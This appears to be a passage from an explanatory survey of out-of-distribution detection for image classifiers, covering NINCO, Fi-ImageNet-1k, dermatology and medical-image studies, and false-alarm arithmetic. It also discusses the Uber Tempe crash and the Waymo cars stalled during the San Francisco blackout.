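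Bitterwolf and colleagues first decided whether each candidate class was outside ImageNet-1K. Each ImageNet-1K class has a list of keywords, which do not always mean exactly the same thing. The orangutan class, for example, lists both the common name and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first keyword. The researchers excluded anything that fitted even one keyword, so Sumatran orangutans could not be in NINCO. A northern elephant seal does count as outside ImageNet-1K, because the nearest ImageNet-1K class is the sea lion, which has visible ears, and the elephant seal has no visible ears.

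The researchers then inspected every photograph themselves instead of hiring labellers, so that they could look up doubtful cases. They removed a photograph if any part of a known object was visible or if they could not tell whether one was. They also removed photographs that did not show the unlisted object, such as pictures of an animal's tracks. As a reminder of the 1,000 known classes, their screen showed the five that a ViT ranked most likely for each photograph. A known object could still remain in NINCO if its class was not among those five and the researchers did not notice it.

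Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's 64 classes to be varied and difficult. The classes are not a random sample of things outside ImageNet's categories, since no one has a list of such things to sample from. A detector's average result on NINCO therefore does not estimate how often it would fail in use.

### Errors by class

The best detector on NINCO was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K that used the Mahalanobis distance as its score. It accepted 27.5% of the unlisted photographs, averaged over the 64 classes, but the rate for individual classes ranged from 0% to 98%. The table compares it with a ConvNeXt with the same pretraining and score.

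| Unlisted class | Known class often confused with it | Accepted with ViT | Accepted with ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% | 100% |
| cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% | 87% |
| donut | bagel | 84% | 77% |
| chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% | 83% |
| spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% | 75% |
| long-tailed silverfish | – | 8% | 92% |
| gramophone | – | 0% | 88% |

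Many people would also confuse a fur seal with a sea lion, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried eleven scores with the ViT, and with every one it still accepted at least 73% of the fur seals, donuts and quesadillas.

The fur seal photographs contain enough information to identify the animal. A ViT trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. The detector's ViT was also trained on ImageNet-21K, but its final training on ImageNet-1K did not require it to distinguish the two animals.

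The average of 27.5% describes few of the classes well. The detector accepted 10% or less of the photographs in 29 classes and more than half in 17. If a bakery's customers photographed donuts, the detector would accept close to 84% of the pictures. The figures for single classes are less precise than the average because each class has only about 90 photographs. For donuts, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

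Averages can also make a new score look more useful than it is. With the same ViT, MSP accepted 51.9% of images on average and MaxLogit accepted 37.8%. MaxLogit reduced acceptance of scissors from 29% to 9%, but raised acceptance of quesadillas from 86% to 95%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MaxLogit's advantage came mainly from the easier classes and that it was no better than MSP on the hard ones. They recommend publishing results for every class, so that readers can look up the kinds of image that matter to them. They also consider improvement on most classes stronger evidence than a better average.

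NINCO also changed some rankings. With the ViT, ViM was the best score on the older test sets, but Mahalanobis was the best on NINCO. The cause could be NINCO's lack of known objects or its different classes, and the comparison does not separate the two.

### Plain images as unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black images and various kinds of noise, that any detector should flag. They call these sets unit tests, after the checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. Each set has 400 images with the same sizes and file formats as ImageNet photographs. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

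The table shows the share accepted for three of the tests. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The cosine score compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the average direction for each known class and ignores the vector's length.

| Network and score | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
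| ViT, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some scores that did well on photographs did badly on the unit tests. With the ViT, ViM's acceptance rate for NINCO photographs was about 20 percentage points lower than MSP's, but ViM accepted every white image. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers, while the cosine score failed several on only seven. The cosine score's better results fit Müller and Hein's later finding that the Mahalanobis score is unreliable when feature vectors are short.

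A blocked lens or a faulty camera can produce a plain image, so these failures could occur in practice. They would be easy to miss in an average over many kinds of image, so Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest reporting the number of failed tests separately. These failures are easier to fix than the confusion between donuts and bagels, because a simple check of pixel values would catch a completely black or white image.

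### Relabelling the ImageNet validation images

The NINCO photographs contain no objects from the known classes, but most of them come from websites and datasets other than ImageNet, so a detector might recognise some of them by their style. One way to avoid this is to look within ImageNet-1K for images of objects outside its classes, which were included because of labelling mistakes.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReImageNet, a relabelling of all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images. Seven trained annotators first studied the images in each class and wrote down what the class contained in practice. They then drew a box around every known object that a person would notice at first sight. Software suggested boxes and likely classes, which the annotators could accept or ignore.

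They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong and found objects from more than one known class in a third of the images. In 1,886 images (3.8%), they found no object from any known class.

ReImageNet was not designed to test OOD detection, and its annotators preferred to keep images in the dataset. When in doubt, they were to choose "Not sure" instead of "None of ImageNet classes". They were not wildlife experts. In an earlier study, when they reconsidered difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted its answer in about half the cases.

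### The three-stage check behind Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues began with 2,597 images to which the ReImageNet annotators had not assigned a class. The annotators had marked 474 of them as showing no known class and 2,123 as uncertain. The ReImageNet paper gives a smaller total, 1,886. Neither paper explains the difference, but the ReImageNet team was still revising its labels.

One of the images shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, and its original label is "electric ray". For each image, the new annotators had five kinds of evidence:

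- a description by GPT-5.4, which could choose a known class or name something else
- a reverse image search, which might find the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet-1K label, here "electric ray"
- the known classes that a vision-language model considered most similar to the image
- the known classes to which the ReImageNet annotators had often moved other images with the same original label

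The last two kinds of evidence help prevent different mistakes, since the barb might look like some other known fish, or it might belong to a class that people often confuse with electric rays. The annotators had to rule out both before calling the image OOD.

In the first stage, two annotators independently labeled each image as OOD, in-distribution or ambiguous. To label an image OOD, they had to name the object and make sure that no known object was visible anywhere. In the second stage, the researchers compared the two labels and accepted those that agreed. In the third stage, another annotator joined the first two to discuss the remaining images. They marked an image as ambiguous if they could not all agree.

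| ReImageNet mark | Images | OOD | In-distribution | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The 655 OOD images make up Fi-ImageNet-1k. They show 522 different things, and 58% of the images show animals. In 358 images, the object is closely related to the class in the original label, such as a concert tuba labelled as a French horn or a tayra (a relative of the weasel) labelled as a weasel. In the other 297, the object is less closely related to the label, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool or a pattern of hexagons labelled as honeycomb.

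Even trained annotators were often wrong when they said an image contained no known object. The second check found a known object in 197 (42%) of the 474 images that the ReImageNet team had placed in that group. The earlier test of chat models by Kisel and colleagues relied on a similar relabelling by the same research group, so some of the 1,345 images they counted as having no listed class may also contain one, and a model that named it would have been right.

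The three-stage check has its own weaknesses. The annotators saw GPT-5.4's description, which may have influenced them. They also kept only objects they could name, so the set leaves out unlisted things that are hard to identify. The paper is a September 2026 preprint, and the researchers plan to release the images once it is accepted for publication, so others have had little chance to check them.

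### Classifier results

Rozumnyi and colleagues used the other 48,365 validation images as the in-distribution set, after leaving out the ambiguous ones. They tested the same eight classifiers and 21 scores as on ImageNet-O and NINCO. Even with the best score for each classifier, the share of Fi-ImageNet-1k accepted (FPR95) ranged from 64.4% for DINOv3 to 80.2% for ResNet-50. EVA02-L accepted 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. For all eight classifiers, FPR95 was at least 7 percentage points higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on any other test set in the study.

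The choice of score made less difference than it had on NINCO. The table shows some of the results.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | EVA02-L | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| MaxLogit | 87.0% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 73.9% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
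| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

For EVA02-L, 13 of the 21 scores were between 65.0% and 68.2%. For the ViT, the best score accepted 9 percentage points fewer images than MSP. On NINCO, Mahalanobis had improved on MSP by 24 points with a ViT of the same kind. DINOv3 gained the most from a better score, almost 16 points, but still accepted nearly two thirds of the images.

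A poor choice of score could worsen detection more than a good one could improve it. The original Mahalanobis score accepted 93.0% of the images with DINOv3, and ASH-S, which removes or rescales features, accepted 95.7% with the ViT. Mahalanobis++ and its relative version were the safest choices overall, and one of them was the best score for six of the eight classifiers.

How much harder Fi-ImageNet-1k is than older sets depends on the measure. ImageNet-1K-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K photographs, was the hardest of the older sets for EVA02-L. The classifier accepted 48.2% of it and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its best AUROC was about the same on both, at 83.3% and 84.2%. However, ImageNet-1K-OOD contains many known objects. On a sample without them, the classifier's AUROC rose to 91.3%, so Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than the cleaned set by this measure too.

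### The effect of the small sample

With only 655 images, chance could affect the results. If a detector accepts a share p of n independent images, the standard error of the estimate is

√[p(1 − p) / n]

For EVA02-L, p is 0.65 and n is 655, so the standard error is 1.86 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points, or a range of roughly 61% to 69%. The gap between 65% and the 16.9% on NINCO is far too large to be due to chance.

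Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 655 random images from each of the other test sets. Over 1,000 draws from NINCO, EVA02-L's average result was almost identical to its result on the full set, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A small set makes the result less precise but does not systematically raise or lower it.

Chance matters more when the results are close. DINOv3 and EVA02-L differ by only 0.6 points, or about four images. The leading scores for each classifier are also close, and Rozumnyi and colleagues do not claim to have found the best one.

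### Images that had already misled people

The margin of error does not account for how the images were selected. Human labellers had wrongly accepted every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k as an example of a known class, whereas ImageNet-O contains the mistakes of a ResNet-50. A classifier that confuses the same things people do will do badly on Fi-ImageNet-1k, even if it handles most unlisted objects well. The 65% is therefore not an estimate of how often EVA02-L would accept an unlisted object in ordinary use.

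Selection by people does not single out one network's mistakes, so the results for different classifiers are easier to compare than on ImageNet-O, where ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage. The images also went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so differences in style should be small.

Resemblance to a known class explains only part of the difficulty. Vision-language models without added names accepted 83.1% of the close relatives, such as the tuba, and 75.6% of the other images, such as the cloudy sky. They accepted only 60.9% of the images in NINCO.

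### Label errors in the training images

The error rates may also be high because the classifiers learned these mistakes in training. The ImageNet-1K training images came from similar web searches and checks, so some of them probably also show tubas labelled as French horns. A classifier trained on enough such images would learn to accept tubas as French horns, which the test would count as an error.

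The ReImageNet results offer some indirect evidence. Corrected labels raised the measured accuracy of three multimodal chat models by 5 to 6 percentage points, but EVA-02, the same network as EVA02-L, gained only 0.05 points. Its results on 4,150 images explain the small gain. Volkov and colleagues rejected the original labels of these images, though the images do contain a known object. EVA-02 gave a correct new label for 34% of them, but it must also have given the rejected label for at least 33%, because it matched the original labels too often for every match to have come from a correctly labeled image.

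This could mean that EVA-02 learned the labellers' mistakes or that the objects really do look alike. By the same calculation, SigLIP 2, a vision-language model with no training specific to ImageNet, gave the rejected label for at least 14% of the images. So some of the agreement with wrong labels does not require training on ImageNet's labels.

The eight vision-language models also accepted most of Fi-ImageNet-1k, between 71.8% and 87.0% with the best of seven scores that use no added names. This suggests that errors in the ImageNet-1K training labels are not the only cause. The evidence is not decisive, because these models were trained on images and text from the web. If someone labeled a tuba as a French horn on a web page, the mistake could have entered both ImageNet and a vision-language model's training data.

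The ordinary classifiers, with their best scores, accepted 33 percentage points fewer images than the vision-language models with MCM on NINCO, but only 10 points fewer on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Their advantage could be smaller on Fi-ImageNet-1k because training on ImageNet-1K taught them to accept such images, or because the images are harder for every model.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could remove the unlisted objects from the training images of some classes, retrain a classifier, and see whether it accepts fewer images like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. They would first have to find those objects among more than a million training images. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set and made no claims about the training set.

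## Evidence from medicine and driving

Mislabeling a tuba as a French horn does no harm in a test, but in a clinic or a car, a person or a machine may act on the wrong label. A system that detects an unfamiliar input can withhold a label, refer the case to a person, or move to a safe state, for example by parking. A confident wrong label triggers none of these responses, because the rest of the system cannot distinguish it from a confident correct one.

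*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this as a failure to recognise one's own ignorance. One of its examples is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy speech but is often still highly confident. Another is a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then uses them in an office. The paper also mentions safety checks that depend on trained systems. Such a check could fail on the same unfamiliar input as the system it protects.

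*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) treats anomaly detection as part of monitoring, and compares the caution needed to that at nuclear power plants and in air traffic control. Detectors would warn operators about hazards and malicious use, though malicious users may try to avoid detection. Both papers argue that detectors are needed, but neither measures how much harm a detector would prevent.

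### Rare skin conditions

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a classifier for common skin conditions could flag rare ones. Medical assistants at 17 sites in California and Hawaii photographed patients with ordinary digital cameras, and dermatologists diagnosed each of the 14,427 cases. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases were the known classes. The other 199 conditions, some with only a single case, were too rare for a classifier to learn properly, but together they made up about a fifth of the collection.

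The researchers divided the rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test, with no condition or patient in more than one group. The test had 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 cases of rare conditions that were absent from the labelled training data. All the cases came from one collection, so a detector could not pick out the rare conditions by differences between data sources.

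| Method | Rare conditions in training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | no | 68.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| MSP | no | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier Exposure with MSP | yes | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all rare conditions | yes | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| An extra class for each rare condition | yes | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
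| The same, with an added broad loss | yes | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Five varied networks combined | yes | 83.0% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Outlier Exposure barely helped. Giving each rare training condition its own class worked better, even though none of those conditions appeared in the test. The detector adds up the probabilities of all 68 rare classes. Suppose an unseen condition receives 15%, 12%, 10% and 8% for four of them and 5% for the rest. No single rare class stands out, but the total is 50%. The broad loss trains this total directly, by also asking the network whether each case is common or rare:

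total loss = loss on the exact condition + λ × loss on common or rare

A λ of 0.1 worked best. At 1, accuracy on the common conditions fell to 50.5%.

Roy and colleagues do not say which group is the positive class in their FPR95. Either way, the best system misclassified 61.4% of one group when the researchers held its error rate on the other to 5%.

The gains also depended on training with examples of rare conditions, which a hospital can collect. AUROC was 73.1% with 17 rare conditions in training, only a point above MSP, and rose steadily to 79.4% with all 68.

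The best system had an AUROC of 89.2% for the rare conditions that could cause death or permanent impairment if untreated, compared with 81.4% for medium-risk conditions and 83.3% for low-risk ones. The high-risk result is encouraging but is based on only 64 cases.

### The cost of declining to answer

To choose a threshold, Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake. A wrong label has a penalty of 1, whether the condition is common or rare. Declining to give a label has a penalty of 0.5 if the condition is common, because the patient can still seek advice elsewhere, and no penalty if it is rare. The threshold with the lowest total penalty flagged 92% of the rare cases.

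That threshold suits the test's mix of cases, 44% of which were rare. With the best system's accuracy of 76.3% on common conditions, labelling every test case would incur an average penalty of 0.57 per case, compared with 0.28 for declining every case. If a fifth of the cases were rare, as in the full collection, the penalties would be about the same, at 0.39 and 0.40. If 5% were rare, the penalty would be 0.28 for labelling everything and 0.48 for declining everything. A clinic that sees few rare conditions should therefore let the system label more cases than this test suggests.

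The penalties for errors are also rough, because missing a rash counts the same as missing a potentially fatal condition. The study used stored cases, so it could not show whether doctors or patients would make better decisions after the system declined to answer.

### Detection scores on medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc scores on three medical tasks to see whether the scores that do best on ImageNet also work well on medical images. The classifiers identified dividing cells in tissue samples, surgical instruments in gall bladder operations, and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. The near-OOD images included other types of cancer, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours.

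Gutbrod and colleagues also included CT scans of people from the MRI dataset. These people's diagnoses are among the classifier's classes, but they count the scans as near-OOD because they expect an MRI classifier to be unreliable on them.

The table shows average AUROC on near-OOD images and each score's rank among the 24. SCALE, like ASH, adjusts an image's features before computing an energy score.

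| Score | Medical | Rank | ImageNet | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 96.1% | 1 | 54.5% | 23 |
| ViM | 80.7% | 2 | 72.1% | 19 |
| Residual | 79.8% | 3 | 48.4% | 24 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 78.6% | 4 | 55.4% | 22 |
| SCALE | 59.7% | 10 | 81.4% | 1 |
| ASH | 57.6% | 12 | 79.6% | 2 |
| MSP | 53.2% | 17 | 76.0% | 12 |
| MaxLogit | 48.7% | 23 | 76.5% | 10 |

The four methods that scored best on the medical images were all among the six worst on ImageNet. SCALE did well on ImageNet but was not much better than chance on the medical images.

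The 96.1% figure is misleading, as Gutbrod and colleagues warn. The score uses early layers of the network, which respond to edges and colours, so it is good at detecting a different scanner or stain. It was almost perfect on tissue from another species, prepared at another institution and scanned on another machine. It did much worse when only the cell type changed and the institution and scanner stayed the same. It also needs some unfamiliar examples in advance to set each layer's weight.

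MSP did so badly partly because the classifiers gave high confidence to objects from classes they had not been trained on. The instrument classifier's average confidence was 79% when it correctly labeled instruments as "grasper" in the kind of operation it was trained on, and 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments in operations on pigs. Hendrycks and colleagues selected images for high confidence when they built ImageNet-O, but nobody had done so here, so confident mistakes on unfamiliar objects also occur without that selection.

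Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that features work better than logits on medical images because the images vary less and the classifiers have few classes, but they leave the cause open. Feature-based scores aren't always better in medicine, since MSP beat Mahalanobis on the dermatology images. Roy and colleagues attribute this to having too few cases of some conditions to estimate how their features vary. The difference may also come partly from the data, because most of the unfamiliar sets in *OpenMIBOOD* involved a change of equipment or procedure and the rare skin conditions did not.

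The medical test sets also have less independent data than their size suggests. The 427 familiar images in the surgical test all came from a video of one operation, so another operation might give quite different results.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

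WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that the system could not settle whether the woman was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. According to an official report it quotes, the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path.

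The car approached at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second. It was about 113 metres away when the system first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 24 metres away when the system identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 29 metres to stop from that speed, so there was enough room to stop when the system first detected her but not when it identified the danger.

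The crash is a poor example of a failure on an unlisted class. The system could recognise pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles, and it detected an object, but it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also kept changing the object's label, which is quite different from the confident mistakes that models make on ImageNet-O.

The crash is better evidence of what happens after a system fails to understand a scene. The system was designed not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and it relied on the human operator to step in. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing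 factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. Handing control to a person is therefore a weak safeguard if that person has stopped paying attention, and the NTSB regards such inattention as a typical effect of automation.

An investigation of one crash can establish how it happened, but not how often such failures occur. The changing labels might have served as a warning, for example, but the case does not show how often labels change on drives that end safely. The NTSB is also investigating a more recent collision, in which a car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The US road safety regulator opened its own evaluation of that crash on 28 January 2026. The NTSB's account does not yet give a probable cause, so the crash is not yet evidence for or against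 a problem with unfamiliar inputs.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise mostly false alarms when almost every input is familiar. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, 100 of which show something outside its list of classes. Its detector has an FPR95 of 18%, the best result for the classifier EVA02-L on ImageNet-O. This means it misses 18% of unfamiliar images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It flags 82 of the 100 unfamiliar images, but also 5% of the 99,900 familiar ones, or 4,995. Only 82 of the 5,077 alarms, or 1.6%, are real.

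In general, if a share π of the inputs is unlisted, and the detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the familiar ones, then

share of alarms that are real = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

With r at 82% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on π:

| Unlisted images in 100,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 820 | 4,950 | 14.2% |
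| 20,000 | 16,400 | 4,000 | 80.4% |

The last row has about the same share of unlisted cases as the dermatology collection. At that share, most of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In the first row, a reviewer would look at about 62 images for each unlisted one. If the only purpose is to find unlisted objects, that is worthwhile only when missing one is worse than reviewing 62 images. Some of the false alarms would still be useful, because they would include familiar objects that the classifier had labelled wrongly.

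A better detector would hardly change the first row if it kept the same threshold rule. Even with an FPR95 of 0%, it would raise 100 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 2% of its alarms would be real. Moving the threshold to accept 99.9% of familiar images would reduce the false alarms to about 100. If the detector still caught 50 of the unlisted images, a third of its alarms would be real. However, FPR95 doesn't measure how many it would catch at that threshold, and few of the studies described here report results for it.

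False alarms are an even greater problem in driving. If a car's camera produces ten images a second and the detector flags 5% of the familiar ones, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. The car could not brake for every one. A practical system would have to combine evidence over several images or reserve its strongest response for the clearest cases. A test on single photographs does not measure how well either approach works.

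### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Asking a person for help also becomes difficult when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak and put out traffic lights at major intersections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

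Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the Saturday of the blackout. The blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

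To see how such a backlog can grow, suppose the remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 200. If a blackout raises this to 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes an hour to reach the front. A policy of asking for help can therefore fail during the event for which people most need it, even if it works well on ordinary days.

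Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts more weight on lost contact with the remote staff, since the outage also affected mobile phone networks. Waymo's explanation is first-hand, but it comes from the company responsible. Waymo also doesn't say how many cars stopped or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings are not enough to work out a failure rate.

Stopping caused problems for other people. Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo suspended its service in the city a little after 7 p.m. that Saturday, and that the company said this was partly to keep the way clear for emergency workers. During the blackout, Waymo also told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in groups. Service resumed on Sunday. Axios raises the possibility that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

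According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Stopping a car that is uncertain may be reasonable for its own passengers but make the problem worse for the rest of the fleet.

By January 2026, Waymo was changing its software to give the cars more information about regional power failures, according to Smart Cities Dive. This should help in another blackout, but it does less for a kind of emergency that the company has not anticipated.
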